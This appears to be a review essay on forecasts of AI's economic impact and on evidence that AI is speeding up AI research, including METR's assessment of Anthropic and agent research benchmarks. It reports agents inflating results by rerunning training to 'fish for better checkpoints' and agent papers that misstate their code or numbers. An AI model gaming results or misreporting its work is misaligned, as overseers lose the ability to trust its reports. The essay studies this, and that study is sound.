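If workers put all the time they say they save into extra output, the gain would already exceed Acemoglu's figure for the decade. Saving 21 minutes an hour on 6.3% of hours saves about 2.2% of all hours. Multiplying that by labour's share of income, about 60%, gives a productivity gain of roughly 1.3%. But people misjudge how much time they save, and they may use that time for something other than work.

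Other economists disputed Acemoglu's inputs from the start. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept his framework but covered more occupations and based its adoption timeline on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing.

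Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If a task becomes a thousand times cheaper, the gain in output depends on how much the economy can do with the extra supply.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, assume that every task is essential and that plenty of one can do little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 its rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold, and the shuttle exploded regardless of how well its other parts worked.

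The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At zero, the tasks must come in fixed proportions. At one or above, no task is essential, and an infinite supply of a single task makes total output infinite. With σ at one half and two equally important tasks performed in amounts a and b, output is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

If a and b are both 1, output is 1. Raising a to 10 raises output to 1.8, and even an infinite a would raise it only to 2, because b is still 1. The first row of the Amdahl table has the same figures because Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean.

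For a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP, Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from making it infinitely productive as

(1/(1 - s))^(σ/(1 - σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited free supply would raise GDP by about 2%. The same analysis puts cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work raises GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3, the preferred value, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. In a later article, Jones puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs and still gets a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

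History gives the weak-links view some support. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do algebra instantly, but a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones allows that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

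The detailed evidence is less reliable. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

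### When workers move to the bottleneck

Weak links limit output much less if workers and machines can move to them. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated that if AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people still do the other 10%, output rises 100-fold when σ is one half. The formula for infinite productivity above gives only a tenfold rise for the same case because it leaves everyone in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu instead move all the freed labour and equipment to the remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much.

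| Tasks left to people | σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| One tenth | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Real economies lie between the last two columns. An accountant can move to a related office job within months but cannot become an electrician or a nurse that quickly. The last column is the better guide in the long run. Workers can also move in the full version of Jones and Tonetti's model.

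Both columns also assume an infinite supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. The stock of chips is far larger now. Still, if AI multiplied the input to each task by only ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

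### When no task is left for people

The case for explosive growth, which economists usually define as more than 30% a year, rests on a feedback loop. If machines could do all work, including research, an economy that doubled its output could double its investment and in time have twice the machines and twice the research. The extra machines alone would double output again. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%, which would bring the total increase in output to about 2.5-fold. The next round of investment would then be larger, and growth would accelerate. Today the loop breaks because investment cannot double the number of workers.

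Some shortages would not stop explosive growth. Even if a lack of land or energy meant that doubling the number of machines raised output by only about 60%, better technology would make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent it, because countries would have to coordinate strict rules for decades while giving up enormous gains.

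Epoch AI built a similar loop into *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing power to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. When they added constraints that slow growth, such as uncertain investors and workers who cannot change tasks, the model still produced growth of 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

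GATE's forecasts for particular years are much less convincing. Its default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called "far too aggressive to be plausible". The same settings implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas the industry now invests close to $1 trillion a year. The model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through the economy, and its "full automation" means only that AI can do every task, whether or not anyone uses it. It therefore leaves out most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider important.

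How much that omission matters depends on how long adoption takes. With GATE's value for σ, about 0.6, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives at most a 2.5-fold rise in output when AI automates 30% of tasks. A rise of that size works out to growth of about 20% a year over five years, or about 3% a year over 30 years. Economists who agree on the final gain could therefore still disagree about whether growth would be explosive.

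### The assumption that separates the models

In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth also explodes once machines can do every task. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 2.3% a year in 2040 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. If 5% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the pace at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

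The mathematics is therefore largely common ground. The models differ in how quickly the set of tasks that need people shrinks, and whether it ever disappears. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, automation adds

x/(1 - σ)

to annual growth, where x is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With σ at 0.3, their historical rate of 1.7% a year adds about 2.4 percentage points, and the computer industry's 4% adds 5.7. To get 30 points, the share would have to shrink by 21% every year.

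Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to different expectations about robots. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. In the blogger's view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Energy and materials would still limit growth, but investment can increase their supply more readily than it can increase the number of people.

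New occupations have absorbed displaced workers in the past, but theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that an AI system better than people at everything would take the new jobs too. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the two sides dispute the premise, and theahura does not say when such a system would exist. The blogger discusses customers who prefer human work, dismissing them as a tiny part of the economy, but not other tasks that people keep for reasons besides skill. For example, a law that requires a doctor's signature creates a bottleneck however good the software is.

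Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that hold back the rest, so the worst bottlenecks may attract the most money. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a related result from Davidson and co-authors, that growth can explode despite bottlenecks provided automation advances fast enough.

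An economist can believe in weak links without expecting slow growth. Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper sets σ at one half, leaves out robots, and assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
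|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. The first scenario is close to Acemoglu's view and the third is closer to *AI 2027*. The difference between them depends mainly on how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves on each task.

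### What national statistics can detect by now

The doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 is weak evidence of an AI boom, because productivity growth also rises and falls with recessions, recoveries and investment in general.

A rough calculation shows why productivity data are still weak evidence of AI's effect. If productivity growth, AI aside, typically differs from its average by about one percentage point in any year, averaging over four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, reduces that noise to half a point. An effect has to be about twice as large as the noise to stand out, so AI would have to add about one point a year to be detectable by now. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points a year would take about eight years to detect, and Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 would take centuries. If AI's effect grew during the period, as it probably would, the smaller early gains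 would lower the average and delay detection further.

The statistics therefore rule out only that explosive growth has already started. The US economy is growing far more slowly than the 12% or 20% a year that accompanies automating 30% or 40% of tasks in the GATE model. But the figures can't show whether Acemoglu's forecast or one ten times larger is right. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so an economy headed for extreme change would look fairly ordinary today.

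Employment data are more detailed, since researchers can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it cannot. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

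The American and French results are consistent, because a firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which affects beginners first. The Canadian result suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, can hurt young workers at the same time. It does not explain why a gap opened between exposed and other jobs in the United States and France, but the industries might also differ in ways unrelated to AI that would explain it.

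Even a clear effect on jobs would not show how much AI adds to output. Jones expects automation to raise pay in some occupations and cut it in others, depending on whether the job still has weak links, the tasks that have not been automated. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks could make the remaining work more valuable, but an Uber driver whose car drives itself has no such tasks left. Total employment could stay flat while pay rose in some occupations and fell in others. Firms could also hire less because they expect AI to save labour, even if it has not yet saved them any.

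## Whether AI can speed up AI research without wider adoption

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. If AI can do the research that produces better AI, capability could rise steeply while most of the economy has hardly begun to adapt. Whether AI can do that research may therefore settle the dispute over what sets the pace of AI progress.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea that AI could speed up AI research to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

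People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean much less than that. Narayanan describes a wide range of meanings. At one end, a language model suggests changes to a model's design, a program tests them, and the company keeps those that work. Laboratories have done simpler versions of this for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. The evidence from 2026 falls between the two.

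### The feedback loop and its conditions

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work of a given quality that those chips can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement. But each improvement takes more work than the last, because the easy ideas run out.

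The number r describes which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, counting all the effort spent so far. For efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are there to do it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

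2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r - 1)

When r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. Doublings take progressively longer if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
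| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the first row, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months, though physical limits would stop the growth before then. In the last row, the feedback loop gradually weakens. Progress might still be fast in that case because companies can keep buying chips, but AI's contribution to its own improvement would no longer drive it.

Nobody knows r for AI software with any confidence. Laboratories have hired more researchers, bought more chips and improved their algorithms all at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from effort. For technology in general, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that doubling research yields a 25% improvement, which corresponds to an r of about a third. AI software has improved much faster than most technology, but this alone does not show that r is high, because research on it has also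 grown much faster.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times faster.

Computing power for experiments is another possible limit. A researcher with an idea for training models usually has to train one to see whether the idea works, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research output by only 41%, the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. In the worst case, the extra researchers add nothing because they are waiting for chips. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers need fewer experiments. In Sherburn's TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as human experts to reach the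 same score.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the field, found systems that retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. None had yet shown self-improvement that reliably speeds up. However, the most advanced work happens inside companies, which publish little of it.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

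The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens.

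METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
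| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the scores of internal models rule that out.

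METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

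Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Saying "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, and Lewis's objection that no such scale exists applies here too.

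In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future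 models, not because of what it had observed.

METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI now helps Anthropic improve its models, and weaker evidence about how much. It does not show that an explosion has begun, because a company would also progress twice as fast if its tools doubled its pace once and then brought no further gains. To show that r is above 1, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising for reasons other than extra chips and staff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

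### What the laboratories count

AI companies publish many figures about their use of AI, and most of them measure activity.

| Company | Figure for 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | Share of code |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August | Delegation, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
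| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday | Running time |
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October | Success at assigned tasks |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute | Human involvement |

Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at 80% in May. The share was more than 90% in September, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). According to the filing, each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

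A 45-fold increase in code must mean a smaller increase in research. Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 time-horizon paper, argues that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. For someone who used to spend half the day coding, that limit is twofold. If the amount of code has grown far more than this, people are probably having AI write a lot of code that they once wouldn't have bothered to write. Some of it may be useful, such as an extra test or a better chart, but its value per line must be lower. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind his model, so his argument does not settle the size of the true gain.

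Narayanan reaches a similar view by looking at ordinary software companies. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Coding was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, the whole job would be 1.5 times faster. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan adds that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He also warns of a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from the same few models.

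The 26% figure, up from under 1% in February, is a closer measure of research than a count of code. But Claude led that work under human supervision, and the share at Anthropic's highest level of automation was 0%. Staff opinions would not settle the matter either. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

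OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post cautions that overall progress probably will not keep up with the measures of activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that one of those measures counts the hours agents spend running, not discoveries or better models.

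By November the company had a more useful measure, the share of assigned tasks that agents finish unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put it at 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that required complex code for running models. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. People choose which tasks to give agents, so part of the rise since March could reflect better choices.

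According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and to organisational investment.

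A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI may help a company release models more often without making its index rise faster if each release brings a smaller improvement. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something near the modest end of Narayanan's range. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend and the interview does not. It also shows that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without visibly changing the pace of progress. Anthropic may be getting more from similar tools, or its index may be more sensitive to what those tools improve.

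### Research without an answer key

Well-specified tasks are only part of research. Somebody also has to pick a question, decide what would count as an answer, and recognise when an approach has failed. Three studies from 2026 tested AI agents on whole research projects.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can make a discovery that people have already made but that the agent has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way for a model to teach itself from its own mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Fable 5 achieved no gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training.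 Its method also seems to have come from earlier work.

Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up much of the time saved. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its result, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. However, InnovationEval covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say current models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

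*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The study came from CRUX, a research group whose core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model is facing data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of tokens and access to GPUs. The researchers who had submitted the original papers, and so knew the questions exceptionally well, then reviewed the agent's papers. They gave one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

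The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas.

Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other dropped all its ideas within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data, and spent the rest of the week writing up a negative result. Each used less than half of its token budget. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

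Kirgis and colleagues see a possible way forward in that last failure. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, a laboratory could use its judgements as training rewards. However, the researchers could not tell whether their AI reviewer could recognise good papers, because it had only bad ones to review.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, so a faulty setup is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They also do not know how much work at leading laboratories is open-ended in this sense and how much consists of improving a known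 score.

The third study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is larger but covers computational science instead of AI. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted every project, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the records.

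The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single condition. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. The judge was an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine competitors and received the best scores. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines the same submissions, explains that the judge graded each one four times and had to cite evidence for every verdict. These measures reduce random errors but not any consistent bias the judge has towards work like its own. Even so, hardly any of these papers would have been safe to use without a thorough human check.

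### Proofs and the "growing chasm"

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked automatically and on open-ended ones. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 show how far AI has come on tasks of the first kind. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that in October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang-Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science about how fast certain problems can be solved. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. A system built by the start-up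 Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of checkable results. A computer program can confirm every step of a finished proof, so an agent can discard many failed attempts with little effort. Someone had also stated each problem precisely, often decades earlier. The proofs therefore do not show that AI can choose good questions or recognise a promising result in messy data, which the CRUX agents failed to do.

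They do show that a program can check the result of a task that demands original ideas, even if it cannot check creativity itself. In July, Narayanan called creativity the epitome of an unverifiable task and thought that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow domains. That is hard to maintain after the autumn. Khanna, Putterman and Song, who solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, wrote that the main ideas of their paper were "entirely generated by AI".

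A task can be hard even when its results are easy to check, especially in AI research. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 research tasks with automatic scoring. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent is graded on how much of the gap between them it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The figures are low partly because the scale ends at a perfect score. If that score is an error of zero, nobody could reach it on ordinary text, because text is not fully predictable. But the results suggest that automatic scoring doesn't guarantee quick progress, since experiments in model training are slow, expensive and noisy, unlike steps in a proof.

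So a gap exists, but it depends on how many resources an attempt takes and whether somebody has already defined the problem, as well as on whether a program can mark the answer. It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. To show that, researchers would have to measure performance on both kinds of task repeatedly on comparable scales, and most tests of open-ended research have been run only once so far. However, Lee and colleagues' results can be used to compare successive models.

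| Models | Papers that passed the integrity check | Project-specific criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | 0 of 15, then 4 | 67%, then 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 15, then 11 | 75%, then 84% |

These are large gains within a few months. METR's graders rated AI's attempts at designing evaluations as clearly below their bar, then as borderline about a year later. Performance on open-ended research is therefore low but rising, and none of these figures shows it falling further behind.

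### If the loop works, what remains outside it

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI failing at research. In the September note, Narayanan sets aside his own group's findings about models' weaknesses because models may soon overcome them. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He thinks people would remain a bottleneck even if AI automated every task.

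His July keynote separates four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them automatically brings about another. He expects near-term self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient, because a program can measure both, but not to make them humanlike. Economic transformation would still have to wait for changes in firms, laws and professional practice. Some goals also have limits that intelligence can't remove. For example, chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead.

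In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) defends a related position without economic arguments. He thinks AI tools are making it much easier to engineer large models and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but he denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff.

The argument about outside limits is convincing for medicine and the economy as a whole, but less so for AI capability. The feedback loop needs speed and efficiency, since a more efficient model lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems also learned to do open-ended research, they could work on whatever still separated them from people without hospitals or courts slowing them down. Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong is therefore important. Their remaining argument is that AI must learn from the world at the world's pace, but this applies less strongly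 to a laboratory's internal research than to a new drug or a driverless taxi.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI is already starting to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, who argues that outsiders underestimate progress because AI companies have stronger models than the public and far more computing power to run them.

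Claude's share of research work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that trend is least reliable for predicting when AI will do the last tenth of the work, because companies presumably hand over the easiest work first. That last tenth can hold back all the rest, and the CRUX and InnovationEval results suggest that it includes judging whether research is good. Todd's dates are possible if AI's judgment improves as quickly as the integrity scores in Lee and colleagues' study. If it improves slowly, Anthropic could automate 90% of its research and its human researchers would still set the pace of progress.

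Narayanan wants people to keep that role even if AI could take it over. He sees the human bottleneck as a means of control, and he thinks regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, is more important and more practical than limiting computing power. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that such a loop "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

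## How the two sides' predictions have fared

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected AI never to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most of the normal technology thesis is about what will happen over decades, but researchers can test these two predictions now. The predictions also matter for safety, because Narayanan and Kapoor think people could control even very advanced AI much more easily if it had no special power to persuade.

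### How much room there is above the best forecasters

AI beats people easily at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They expect much of the error in forecasting to be irreducible because events depend partly on chance, and they think skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what they mean. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event, given everything anyone could know, is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

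p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 40% can expect a score of 0.30, one who says 60% can expect 0.22, and one who says 70% can expect 0.21, the best possible. The forecaster who says 60% is already within 5% of the best score, so a good forecaster has much less room to improve than a poor one.

Nobody can observe the true chance, however, so nobody knows how close the experts are to the limit. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think people have reached it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a biological limit. People forecast with polls, training and computers, and the irreducible error falls when better data become available. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a trained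 team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the predictive information in the data, so extra computation gives AI no decisive advantage.

This answers the point about evolution, but it gives no independent evidence that expert teams are near the limit. It also makes the prediction harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI can improve both the AI and the expert teams, and a team allowed to copy the best AI forecaster can hardly do worse than it. The original prediction mentioned only "simple automated tools", so a fair test compares AI with experts without an AI forecaster of their own.

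### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs such a test by putting the same questions to a team of professional forecasters and to AI systems, which it calls bots. It forms a team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. A negative score means the bots were less accurate than the professionals.

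| Tournament | Bot team's score per question | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

As late as mid-2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend of bots gaining on professional forecasters. A year later, the professionals' lead had almost vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

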